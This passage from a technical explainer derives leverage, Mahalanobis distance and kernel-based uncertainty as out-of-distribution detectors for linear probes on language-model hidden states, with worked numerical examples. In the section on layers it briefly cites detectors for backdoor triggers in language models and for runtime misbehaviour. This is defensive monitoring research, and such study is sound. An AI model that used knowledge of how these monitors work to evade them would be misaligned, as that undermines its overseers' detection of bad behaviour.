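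The second change matters more for OOD detection. Suppose labels near the training state (3, 1, 0) have a noise variance of 2, while those near c still have 0.25. The predictive variance is then above 2 at (3, 1, 0) and remains 1.25 at c. Predictive variance therefore ranks an ambiguous but familiar input as more suspicious than one in a direction the data never covered. The epistemic part alone, h^T S h, avoids this problem, so it is the better detector whenever the model includes varying noise.

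Assuming constant noise when it isn't constant causes a different problem, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with a dense region of data and one isolated point elsewhere. The dense region determines the estimate of σ². The isolated point is a training point, so its leverage is below 1 and its predictive variance is below 2σ². If the estimate of σ² is small, the error bar at the isolated point is narrow, even though a single label provides no evidence about how noisy the labels are there.

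### Logistic probes

Many probes are classifiers, such as the logistic probe, which computes a weighted sum s = w^T h, called the logit, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^-s). The posterior for its weights has no exact formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. The inverse covariance of this Gaussian is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log posterior at that point.

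For one example with label y equal to 0 or 1, the negative log-likelihood is log(1 + e^s) − ys. Its first derivative with respect to s is p − y, and its second is p(1 − p). Since s = w^T h, the curvature with respect to the weights is p(1 − p) h h^T. Summing over the training states and adding the prior gives

S = (Σ p_i(1 − p_i) h_i h_i^T + I/τ²)^-1.

The weighted sum replaces G, and the score of a new state is the variance of its logit, v = h^T S h. Dorseuil and colleagues use the same weights without a prior and trace this form of leverage to Pregibon in 1981. The labels affect v even at a fixed τ², because they determine the fitted probabilities p_i.

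The weight p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches for a training state on the decision boundary. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a confidently classified state counts roughly 1/25 as much. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so a moderate change to the coefficients would barely alter the fit.

This can reverse the ranking. For example, if the four training states have label 1 when their first coordinate is positive and 0 when it is negative, and τ² = 1, the probe's most probable weights are about (0.86, 0, 0). The probe then assigns each training state a probability of 0.93 for its correct class, so each state gets a weight of 0.066. The diagonal of G shrinks from 36, 4 and 0 to 2.4, 0.26 and 0, while the prior still adds 1 to each entry. The scores are 10.6 for a, 7.1 for b and 4.0 for c, the reverse of their order under ridge leverage with λ = 1. The effect is the same as raising λ to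 15 in ridge regression.

The problem is probably common with hidden states. When there are about as many dimensions as training examples, a linear probe can often separate the classes almost perfectly, so most p_i are close to 0 or 1. Unless τ² is large enough to compensate, v then approaches τ²‖h‖², which depends only on the length of h. Computing ridge leverage from the unweighted G avoids this, but the result is no longer the logistic probe's predictive variance.

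### The moderated probability

The Gaussian over weights also changes the probability that the probe should report. Averaging the sigmoid over a logit with mean μ = w^T h and variance v gives, to a good approximation,

moderated probability = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

The approximation replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled cumulative normal curve, for which the average has an exact formula. The term "moderation" appears in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992). A larger v moves the probability closer to 1/2 but never past it, so the probe's classifications stay the same.

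It is tempting to use the moderated probability as an OOD detector, on the reasoning that unfamiliar inputs should come out near 1/2. But consider states along a ray from the origin, h = δr, where r is a fixed direction and δ grows. The mean is δ w^T r and the variance is δ² r^T S r. For large δ the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, δ cancels, and the probability tends to

sigmoid(w^T r / √((π/8) r^T S r)).

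This is a constant that depends on the direction, and it equals 1/2 only if w^T r = 0. Along the first axis of the example:

| State | Plain probability | Moderated probability | Variance v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.929 | 0.858 | 2.7 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.994 | 0.905 | 10.6 |
| (60, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1,064 |
| (600, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.925 | about 106,000 |

The moderated probability moves away from 1/2 as the state gets further from the data. It equals 1/2 for c, but also for every other state with μ = 0, including the origin, where v is 0. The detector therefore has to be the variance v, which grows without limit along every ray and isn't high merely because a state lies on the decision boundary.

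Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved the limit for two-class networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. They scaled the network's input, whereas the calculation above scales h directly. "Fixes" in the title means an improvement over the plain probability, which goes to 1 in almost every direction. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the confidence stays below a bound that is less than 1 but can be close to it. A wider prior lowers the confidence on far-away inputs, but also on familiar ones.

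Their tests on images of random noise, scaled up enormously, show how much the constant can vary. For a network that distinguished two handwritten digits, average confidence was 67.5% on the noise and 79.4% on real digits, and this difference gave an AUROC of 0.996. For a network that classified all ten digits, a case the theorem doesn't cover, average confidence on the noise was 99.9% and the AUROC was 0.096, far worse than chance.

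A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), attributes the remaining overconfidence to the mean and the standard deviation both growing in proportion to δ, so that they cancel. It adds infinitely many features whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with δ³ far away, which sends the probability to 1/2, or to equal probabilities when there are more than two classes. A detector that uses v directly doesn't need this fix. Text also can't be scaled by a factor of 600, so for language models the limit is mainly a warning about the formula.

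### What a Bayesian last layer leaves out

A network with a Bayesian last layer has a distribution over its output weights and fixed values for all its other weights. Fiedler and Lucia also train the earlier layers with the marginal likelihood, but each weight in those layers still has a single value. A linear probe on a frozen language model has the same structure, with the language model supplying the features.

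If every weight were uncertain, the epistemic variance would be approximately g^T A^-1 g, where g is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights and A is the curvature of the negative log posterior. Williams et al. and Kristiadi et al. both give this general form. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the activations h, and a Bayesian last layer uses only these. It omits the other derivatives, which measure how the output would change if the earlier weights changed and produced different features.

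Under this approximation, with the same noise variance and priors, the last-layer variance can never exceed the full variance, because letting the earlier weights change too can only make it easier to shift the prediction at h without disturbing the training predictions.

The other layers are usually left out because including them takes too much memory and computation. For 4,096 activations, the last-layer matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the full matrix for a network with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10^19. Approximations to the full matrix exist, but they are slow and don't always help. On a standard set of small photographs, Kristiadi and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to compute all the test predictions with the last layer alone and 151 seconds with an approximation covering every layer. The all-layer version corrected the failure on the ten digits, raising the AUROC against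 noise from 0.096 to 0.973, but on the photographs it lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.876.

A frozen network computes h exactly and its weights won't change, so h itself is not uncertain. But the posterior also assumes that the label is a linear function of h everywhere, and it represents uncertainty only about which linear function. If the network mapped a page of code to a state in the middle of the English questions, the leverage would be low and the error bar narrow, whether or not those activations had anything to do with difficulty in code.

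## What do the scores reveal about the density of the training data?

For a linear probe, leverage measures how far a hidden state lies from the centre of the training data, relative to the data's spread in that direction. It ranks states exactly as the density of a single Gaussian would, so it can't detect an empty region between two clusters. The error bars of more flexible regressions can follow the density of the training data, but the proofs of this require conditions that a plain linear probe doesn't meet.

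### Leverage as a distance from the mean

The Mahalanobis distance D(h) between a state h and the training data has the square

D²(h) = (h − m)^T C^-1 (h − m),

where m is the mean of the training states and C is their covariance matrix, Σ (h_i − m)(h_i − m)^T / (n − 1). In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between h and the mean. In several dimensions, C^-1 also accounts for correlations, so an unusual combination of ordinary values can be far from the mean.

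The link with leverage depends on whether the regression has an intercept, a constant b that it adds to every prediction. Suppose the ridge penalty applies to w but not to b. Writing the prediction as b + w^T (h − m) instead of b + w^T h changes the value of b and nothing else, so we can treat (1, h − m) as the input. The centred training states sum to zero, which means that the Gram matrix of these inputs splits into two separate blocks. One is the number n, and the other is G_c = Σ (h_i − m)(h_i − m)^T. Inverting each block on its own gives

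ℓ(h) = 1/n + (h − m)^T (G_c + λI)^-1 (h − m).

Since G_c = (n − 1)C, setting λ = 0 turns this into 1/n + D²(h)/(n − 1). *Linear Model and Extensions* states this version for training examples. In the earlier example, beam 4 has a leverage of 0.604 among ten beams, so it is 2.1 Mahalanobis units from the average beam. With a penalty, the second term is a regularised squared distance that gives directions with little spread less weight than D² does.

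*Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022) proves the corresponding identity for centred data, where the 1/n disappears and D² is n − 1 times the leverage. The proof factorises the centred data matrix into a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and a triangular matrix. The squared length of each row of Q is that example's leverage, which gives the distances without forming or inverting C.

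Because of the identity, Mahalanobis distance has the same small-sample problem as leverage. With 160 training states in 4,096 dimensions, C has no inverse. Using its pseudo-inverse instead will usually give all 160 states the same D², (n − 1)²/n = 158.0, whether they are typical or strange.

### Measuring from the origin instead

Without an intercept, ridge leverage measures distance from the origin. For example, if λ = 0 and the training states are the one-dimensional values 9 and 11, G is 81 + 121 = 202, and a test state of 0 has leverage 0²/202 = 0. With an intercept, distance is measured from the training mean, which is 10. G_c is 2, so the same test state has leverage 1/2 + 100/2 = 50.5.

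Both numbers are correct for their own regressions, because a probe without an intercept predicts 0 at h = 0 whatever its weight. But all the training data lie near 10, so a detector that gives 0 the lowest possible score is useless for finding unfamiliar inputs.

The general relationship between the two scores is easiest to see if we write A = G_c + λI. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives

leverage without an intercept = the minimum over t of (h − tm)^T A^-1 (h − tm) + t²/n.

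Setting t = 1 gives the leverage with an intercept. The score without an intercept measures the distance from h to the best-fitting multiple of the mean, plus a small penalty for large multiples. It is therefore never higher than the score with an intercept at the same λ, and it can be far lower. For example, a test state of 20 scores 1.98 without an intercept and 50.5 with one.

Centring matters most when the mean is long compared with the spread around it. In that case, it also helps if unfamiliar inputs produce shorter hidden states than familiar ones, because shrinking a state towards the origin lowers its uncentred score. Subtracting the training mean before fitting the probe gives the centred score, apart from a constant 1/n that doesn't affect the ranking. Appending a column of ones to H and penalising it like the other columns gives a slightly different score, because it moves the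 centre from the mean m to nm/(n + λ), which is closer to the origin.

### One Gaussian

A Gaussian with mean m and covariance S has the log density

log p(h) = constant − ½ (h − m)^T S^-1 (h − m).

With S = C + λI/(n − 1), the Gaussian's log density is a constant minus (n − 1)/2 times the leverage with an intercept. The leverage and the density therefore rank any set of states in opposite orders. The ridge penalty adds the same variance in every direction, which is a standard way to regularise a covariance matrix. Without an intercept, the matching Gaussian is centred on the origin.

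This is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether or not the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. It also means that if one detector uses ridge leverage and another uses a single Gaussian fitted to the same states, any difference in AUROC must come from the centring or the regulariser. This conclusion doesn't apply to detectors that fit a separate Gaussian to each class of training example, because they use several means.

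Even when the states are Gaussian, the densest point is atypical. In 4,096 dimensions, D² from the true mean averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, so nearly all states fall between 3,800 and 4,400. A state exactly at the mean has a D² of 0 and the lowest leverage, but familiar inputs almost never land near it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, warn that a threshold on density can accept inputs from regions of zero probability. They add that the usual alternative, testing whether data are typical, would require sets of inputs instead of single ones. A simpler partial remedy is to flag unusually low scores as well as high ones.

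### Gaps between clusters

Suppose the training states are −11, −9, 9 and 11, which form two clusters with nothing between them. The mean is 0 and G_c is 404. With an intercept and λ = 0, a state of 10, in the middle of the right-hand cluster, has a leverage of 1/4 + 100/404 = 0.50. A state of 0 has a leverage of 0.25, the lowest possible value, even though the nearest training state is 9 units away.

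No choice of λ or threshold can fix this, because the leverage depends on the training data only through n, m and G_c. The states −13.48, −4.49, 4.49 and 13.48 are evenly spaced but have the same mean and the same G_c to within rounding, so every test state gets the same score from either dataset. Real hidden states could have the same problem if, for example, an analyst fitted one probe on short trivia questions and long essays, and the states from a third kind of text fell between the two groups.

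Whether the low score at 0 is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. If the label is a linear function of h, the two clusters determine the line between them very well, and the prediction at 0 is about as good as any other. The low score is a mistake if the detector is meant to recognise text from a new source, or if the relationship could be nonlinear between the clusters.

Adding h² to the regression as a second feature alongside h raises the leverage at 0 from 0.25 to 6.63, while the leverage at 10 stays at 0.50. A state of 0 has an h² of 0, whereas the training states have values of 81 and 121. The regression can now fit a parabola, whose value at 0 can change a lot while its values at the training states barely change.

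Lasserre and Pauwels (2017), in *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in Machine Learning*, study how the Christoffel function changes as the polynomial degree increases. At a point h, this function is the smallest average of P(h_i)² over the training data among polynomials P up to a chosen degree with P(h) = 1. For degree one it equals 1/(nℓ(h)), where ℓ is the unpenalised leverage with an intercept. They prove that as the degree grows, a suitably scaled version falls to zero outside the region that contains the data and stays positive inside it. Even fairly low degrees captured the shape of a cloud of points accurately.

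The other main theorem shows that, when the polynomial degree is fixed and the number of training points grows, the Christoffel function computed from the sample converges to that of the distribution the sample came from. For a linear probe, more data therefore improves the estimate of the single-Gaussian score but never allows the score to detect gaps in the training data's density.

Higher-degree polynomials are impractical for raw hidden states. With 4,096 activations, there are about 8.4 million distinct terms of degree two or less, and the matrix that replaces G would have 7 × 10^13 entries. Kernels avoid building this matrix because they are functions that compute inner products between feature vectors without listing the features. *Kernel-based Outlier Detection using the Inverse Christoffel Function* (Askari, Yang and El Ghaoui, 2018) uses kernels to turn the Christoffel function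 into an outlier detector and reports state-of-the-art results on traditional outlier datasets. A kernel based on distance looked the most promising, although the best method varied a good deal between datasets.

### When error bars follow density

In a 1994 paper on novelty detection, Bishop conjectured that a regression's error bars should widen where training data are scarce. Williams and colleagues, including Bishop, then worked out when this holds. Their simplest case divides the input space into non-overlapping bins and gives the regression one feature per bin, which is nonzero only for inputs in that bin.

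If each feature equals 1 inside its bin, G is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the numbers of training points in the bins. An input in a bin with n_i training points therefore has leverage 1/(n_i + λ), and its epistemic variance is σ²/(n_i + λ). As λ goes to 0, this becomes σ²/n_i, the variance of an average of n_i noisy labels, because the regression's prediction in that bin is simply the average label. A bin of volume V contains about N p V of the N training points, where p is the density there. So

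epistemic variance ≈ σ² / (N p V).

The variance is inversely proportional to the density. In the example with two clusters, an empty bin at 0 would have a leverage of 1/λ, which the analyst can make arbitrarily large by choosing a small λ. But bins are unworkable for hidden states, because cutting each of 4,096 coordinates in half gives 2^4096 bins, and nearly all of them would be empty.

Williams and colleagues extended the result to smoother features by looking at the weights that a regression places on its training labels when it makes a prediction. They call this pattern of weights the effective kernel. If we ignore the prior, the epistemic variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and for a large training set this is approximately

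(σ²/N) ∫ K(h; z)² / p(z) dz,

where K(h; z) is the weight density at location z for a prediction at h. If K has a narrow peak around h, then p(z) is nearly constant wherever K is large, so we can replace it with p(h) and take it outside the integral. The formula becomes σ²/(N p(h) V(h)), where 1/V(h) is the integral of K². V(h) acts as the volume of an imaginary bin around h. For a one-dimensional Gaussian peak with standard deviation r, it is about 3.5r.

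In a plain linear probe with an intercept, the weight on training state h_i is 1/n + (h − m)^T (G_c + λI)^-1 (h_i − m), which changes linearly with h_i and so has no narrow peak. For a prediction at 5 in the two-cluster example with λ = 0, the weights on −11, −9, 9 and 11 are 0.11, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.39. The largest weight goes to 11 although 9 is closer, and more than a quarter of the total weight goes to the cluster on the other side of the gap. The approximation therefore gives no reason to expect linear leverage to follow local density.

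Their simulations used regressions that do form peaks. They drew 1,000 one-dimensional inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians and fitted three regressions, each with a constant and 16 features. The features were Gaussian bumps in the first regression, sigmoid curves in the second and polynomials in the third. They also tested a small neural network with two hidden units, trained on 200 points. In all four models, a plot of the inverse epistemic variance closely resembled the density, and V(h) was roughly constant where data were plentiful. Other experiments with one- and two-dimensional inputs gave similar results.

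Where data were sparse, the peaks became much wider and began to oscillate, so predictions drew on distant labels. Williams and colleagues caution that the inverse relationship is valid "at best" in regions of high density. This limitation matters for OOD detection, which depends on how the score behaves where training data are scarce or absent. In dense regions, noise dominates the total predictive variance. A bin with 100 training points has a predictive variance of 1.01σ², and a bin with 1,000 has 1.001σ², so a tenfold difference in density changes the total by less than 1%. If the noise is constant, the ranking stays the same, but even slight variation in the noise would hide the difference unless the detector uses only the epistemic part of the variance.

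### How leverage scales with density

Pauwels and colleagues give a more precise result for kernel regressions, which fit functions f from a large family and penalise f for being rough. Their starting point generalises the formula for a linear probe from the earlier discussion of extrapolation. They define

C_λ(h) = the minimum of ∫ f(x)² p(x) dx + λ‖f‖², over all functions f in the family with f(h) = 1,

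where p is the density of the training data and ‖f‖ measures the roughness and size of f. The leverage is 1/C_λ(h). (The integral averages over the data where ridge regression sums, so λ here corresponds to the ridge penalty divided by n, and this leverage is n times the usual one.)

The best f is a spike at h. Making the spike narrower reduces its overlap with the training data, which lowers the first term, but it also makes f rougher and raises the second. Suppose the roughness penalty uses derivatives up to order s, as in the Sobolev spaces that the paper takes as its main example, and the spike has height 1 and width r in d dimensions. The first term is then roughly p(h) r^d, the density times the spike's volume. Each derivative of a narrow spike multiplies its size by about 1/r, so the second term is roughly λ r^(d − 2s). The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which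 happens at r = (λ/p(h))^(1/(2s)). Substituting this width back into the total and taking the reciprocal gives

leverage ∝ λ^(−d/(2s)) p(h)^(d/(2s) − 1).

This argument is only a sketch, but Pauwels and colleagues prove the same scaling as λ goes to 0 and give the exact constant, at any point where the density is positive and continuous. These Sobolev spaces require s > d/2, so the exponent on the density is between −1 and 0, and leverage always falls as density rises. With d = 1 and s = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so a region with a tenth of the density has about 3.2 times the leverage. As s grows, the exponent approaches −1, the value Williams and colleagues found for bins.

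Outside the region that contains the data, f can spike while staying at zero on every data point, so only the roughness penalty remains. As λ shrinks, the leverage there grows at least as fast as 1/λ for these kernels, while the leverage inside the region grows more slowly, as λ^(−d/(2s)). With d = 1 and s = 1, reducing λ by a factor of 100 multiplies the leverage inside by 10 and the lower bound outside by 100. A small λ therefore separates the inside from the outside even where the data inside are sparse. The theorems do not cover the boundary of the region or points where the density jumps.

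The relationship between leverage and density weakens in high dimensions unless the penalty involves a very large number of derivatives. For the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖), leverage scales as the density to the power −1/(d + 1), where d is the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, a density a million times lower would raise the leverage by only 0.3%. Densities can differ by much more than that, so the signal doesn't necessarily vanish. But the formula describes the limit λ → 0, so we can infer little from it about how a detector with a realistic training set would behave.

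A finite training set also limits how small λ can be. If λ goes to 0 while the number of training points stays fixed, f can form a separate spike at each point, and the score then depends only on whether h coincides with one of them. Pauwels and colleagues bound the error from using n random training points by a quantity of order 1/(λ²√n), so at λ = 0.01, keeping the bound small would take far more than 100 million points. They call this condition loose and chose λ by trial and error in their own simulations. Those simulations matched the predicted scaling, but the conditions were favourable because the inputs had one dimension, or two in a single illustration, and the calculation weighted an even grid of points by the true density instead of drawing a random sample.

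The theorem doesn't cover a linear probe on hidden states. It assumes that the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, but the linear kernel x^T y changes when both inputs shift by the same amount. The theorem also requires functions that can form a spike at any point, but a linear function that equals 1 at h also equals 1 everywhere on a hyperplane through h and keeps growing beyond it. When G has an inverse, linear leverage converges to its unpenalised value as λ goes to 0, which gives no information about local density.

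Linear leverage also grows as 1/λ for a state outside the span of the training states, such as c in the three-dimensional example, matching the result for points outside the data. Linear leverage can detect a state this way only if the state lies outside that flat subspace.

### The kernel decides

D'Angelo and Henning use this dependence on the kernel to object to Bayesian OOD detection in general. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) uses a thought experiment to challenge the common argument that a Bayesian neural network is uncertain wherever it has seen no data, so its epistemic variance should expose unfamiliar inputs. If a model allows only two functions, which differ everywhere, a few observations are enough to rule one out. The epistemic variance then correctly drops to zero everywhere, including far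 from any observation, so it can't be used to tell where the data were.

A linear probe has many more than two possible functions, but it behaves similarly. Once the training states cover every direction, adding more states from the same source shrinks the epistemic variance at any fixed h towards zero, whether h lies in a cluster, in a gap between clusters or far outside the training data.

To study neural networks without approximating the inference, D'Angelo and Henning used networks with infinitely wide layers. With a suitable prior, such a network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a kernel k(x, y), which is the prior covariance between the predictions at x and y. The epistemic variance at a new input x is then

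k(x, x) − Σ β_i(x) k(x, x_i),

where the coefficients β_i depend on x and the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is what the training data remove.

With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2l²)), the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training point reduces it only within a few multiples of the length scale l. The total reduction resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point. D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance loosely as a constant minus the density. They found that the analogy fails for kernels from networks with ReLU layers, because the prior variance changes with the input and the kernel's value doesn't reflect the distance between inputs.

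A linear probe also fails on both counts. Its kernel is τ²x^T y, so its prior variance grows with the squared length of x. Under Williams and colleagues' formula for the effect of one training point, a given training state removes a share of a new state's prior variance that depends only on the angle between the two. It removes the same share from a state in the same direction but a thousand times further from the origin.

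D'Angelo and Henning placed 50 two-dimensional training points in two concentric rings and measured uncertainty at the centre and between the rings. The RBF kernel and networks built from RBF units gave high uncertainty in both empty areas, but ReLU networks did not. Finite-width networks, which they sampled with a slow but accurate method, behaved much like infinite-width ones.

The RBF kernel's advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning fitted Gaussian processes to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and used the uncertainty to detect other digits and pictures of clothing. The average AUROC was 0.892 on other digits and 0.979 on clothing for an RBF kernel with l = 5, and 0.884 and 0.995 for a one-layer ReLU kernel. The difference on digits is well within the variation between pairs. On clothing, the ReLU kernel did slightly better, although its uncertainty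 has no known link to density. D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's weakness to measuring distance between pixels. Some OOD images were closer to a training image than some in-distribution test images were, so no length scale could separate the two groups.

They suggest that an RBF kernel might work better with a measure of distance that reflects similarity between images. Hidden states are an obvious candidate, since a network may place similar inputs close together even when their raw forms differ. Applying the RBF kernel to hidden states takes only a small change to the n by n formula for leverage. Every inner product becomes a kernel value:

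ℓ(h) = (k(h, h) − k^T (K + λI)^-1 k) / λ,

where K contains the kernel values between training states and the vector k contains those between the training states and h. For the two clusters at −11, −9, 9 and 11, with l = 2 and λ = 0.1 for the RBF kernel and no penalty for the other two scores, the results are:

| New state | Linear leverage | With h² added | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (inside a cluster) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
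| 0 (in the gap) | 0.25 | 6.63 | 10.0 |
| 30 (far outside) | 2.48 | 401 | 10.0 |

The RBF score detects the gap, but it levels off at 1/λ. Once a state is a few length scales from all the training data, moving further away makes no difference to the score, whereas linear leverage keeps growing. A length scale that is too short would also give ordinary new states scores near 1/λ, and one that is too long would give low scores to states in the gaps. D'Angelo and Henning note that the analogy with density estimation probably becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows, and neither of the 2021 papers tested an RBF kernel on a trained network's hidden states.

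Making uncertainty follow the density of the training data can also conflict with predicting well. In another of their experiments, the true function was periodic. A kernel that assumed periodicity had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but its uncertainty didn't reflect where the data lay. Its confidence outside the data was justified because the periodicity assumption was correct. Likewise, if the property a linear probe reads really is linear in h, the probe's confidence outside the data is justified, and a detector that flagged every gap in the data would reject good predictions.

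Switching to an RBF kernel also loses much of the computational saving that makes ridge leverage attractive. The linear probe's matrix G no longer contains enough information, so the analyst has to store the training states and invert K + λI separately. With 10,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions, scoring one new state takes roughly 140 million multiplications instead of 17 million. The score also becomes the predictive variance of a second regression, with different assumptions about the label, rather than that of the linear probe.

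## How is a leverage detector set up on a real network?

To set up a leverage detector, an analyst collects hidden states from familiar inputs, builds G from most of them and uses the rest to choose the score above which the detector flags an input. The scaling, penalty and threshold can all change which inputs it flags. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from tests of Mahalanobis distance on image models. Mahalanobis distance ranks states in the same order as leverage when both use a single mean and the same penalty. However, most of the tested detectors used a separate mean for each class, so their results apply only partly to leverage.

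### Layer and token position

A detector that checks inputs to a particular probe should use the probe's own layer and token position, because leverage computed anywhere else comes from a different regression. The blog post *Leverage in High Dimensions* similarly recommends a network's last hidden layer, because the network's output is a linear function of that layer and the leverage there applies directly to the output.

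A detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs in general can use any layer. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that research on image classifiers has moved from using several layers to only the features just before the output. The best layer seems to vary between language models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its detector therefore scores the change in the hidden state between every pair of neighbouring layers and combines the results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits a mean and covariance at every layer.

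A text has one hidden state per token, so the detector needs a rule for reducing them to one score. The backdoor detector uses the last token's state. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, averages the token states of the second-to-last layer. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by a vision-language model, computes a distance for each token position and takes the maximum. It reports that scoring positions separately worked better.

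An average can hide a single strange token, since in a text of 500 tokens a change in one token moves the average by only 1/500 as much. The maximum tends to rise with text length, because a longer text has more chances of a high score. This isn't a problem for the robot model, which has a fixed number of positions. Whatever the rule, G must contain the same kind of vector that the detector will score. Averages vary much less than single-token states, so a detector built from single tokens would give almost any average a low score.

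### Centring and scaling

The analyst next subtracts the training mean from every state, including new ones, so that the score measures distance from that mean instead of from the origin. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Fadnavis, 2026) recommends also dividing each activation by its standard deviation in the training data.

Without a penalty, dividing each activation j by its standard deviation s_j does not change leverage, because the change in G exactly cancels the division. With a penalty, the division is equivalent to keeping the original activations and replacing λI with a diagonal matrix whose entries are λs_j². Activations that vary more therefore get a larger penalty.

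Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 across 10,000 training states. Their entries in G are 1,000,000 and 100. A penalty of 1,000 hardly affects the first but reduces the second's contribution to the score by 91%. After scaling to unit standard deviation, both entries are 10,000 and the penalty reduces both contributions by 9%. Scaling helps if unfamiliar inputs show up in activations that normally vary little, but it also amplifies any noise in them.

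Scaling each activation separately doesn't remove the correlations between them, so some combinations of activations can still vary very little. Removing the correlations too would make G a multiple of the identity matrix, and every λ would then give the same ranking as λ = 0.

### Dividing each state by its length

Some detectors also divide each vector by its length, which keeps only its direction. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 image classifiers, using the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Without this step, the detector for a strong classifier, SwinV2-B, accepted 58.2% of the OOD images in one test set, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The detector for a less accurate classifier accepted only 31.3%.

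The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Longer vectors got higher scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black images, for example, often produce small activations, so detectors of this kind tend to accept them. Dividing each vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance consistently improved detection across the 44 models.

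Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, later found a smaller and less consistent benefit. Dividing by length lowered the average FPR95 over 12 image models and five OOD datasets from 37.2% to 36.0%. It lowered one model's FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8% but raised another's from 35.7% to 38.7%. They also tried dividing by a power of the length, ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 removes length. The best β differed between models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing β separately for each model, using only familiar data, lowered the average to 35.3%.

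Computing leverage involves inverting a similar matrix, so vector length can distort it too. However, Müller and Hein trace the problem largely to differences in average length between classes, and a detector with a single mean doesn't divide activations into classes. Neither study tested language models.

Keeping the length can also help when the detector is used to check a probe's inputs. If a state points in a familiar direction but is ten times as long as usual, it contributes ten times as much to the prediction. A detector that uses only directions will miss this extrapolation if the probe uses raw states. Fitting the probe on the same normalised states removes the mismatch. Otherwise, a separate check on length would catch the extreme cases.

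### Accumulating G

The analyst can build G without storing the states by adding each state's outer product hh^T to a running total. For d = 4,096, G has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, however many states are added. Because G is symmetric, adding a state takes about 8.4 million multiplications. Adding 10,000 states takes 84 billion, about as many as a language model with 8 billion parameters performs to process ten tokens. Producing the hidden states therefore takes far more computation than summarising them.

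If the mean isn't known in advance, G can be centred afterwards using G_c = G − nmm^T, but this subtraction can lose precision. An activation with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 adds about 1,000,001 per state to the diagonal of G, and the subtraction removes 1,000,000 of that. 32-bit numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so little of the remaining 1 is reliable. Using 64-bit numbers for the sum largely solves the problem but doubles the memory to 134 megabytes. Subtracting a rough mean, taken from the first few hundred states, before accumulating G also helps.

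Monitoring all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 32 such matrices, or about 2.1 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The backdoor detector instead stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation, which is 8,192 numbers per layer. It therefore can't detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

### Choosing λ

A probe's λ is usually the value that gives the best predictions on held-out labels. *Leverage in High Dimensions* recommends using the same λ for the leverage, which is correct if the goal is to compute the probe's predictive variance. That λ may be wrong for detection, because λ also sets how much weight the score gives to directions in which the training states barely vary, and the probe may predict well without using those directions.

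For example, suppose 10,000 Gaussian training states have 10 strong directions with variance 100 and 100 weak directions with variance 0.01. The eigenvalues of G are then about 1,000,000 and 100. The label depends only on the strong directions, and half of its variance is noise, σ². Now consider two kinds of OOD input, one with twice the usual standard deviation in every weak direction and the other with twice the usual standard deviation in every strong direction. The approximate results for two penalties are:

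| λ | Extra prediction error on familiar inputs | AUROC, weak directions shifted | AUROC, strong directions shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011σ² | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The larger penalty improves prediction because it shrinks 100 weights that should be zero. It also makes a shift in the weak directions harder to detect, so the detector misses many inputs shifted that way. When the shift is in the strong directions, the larger penalty improves detection too, because ordinary variation in the weak directions no longer hides the shift.

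The right λ for detection therefore depends on the directions in which real OOD inputs deviate. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) studied this with medical images. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the feature vectors of familiar images, then examined its reconstruction errors. More than 90% of the errors' variance on familiar images lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Unfamiliar images had larger errors, and the average ratio of their errors to those of familiar images was 1.64 times as high in the remaining, low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

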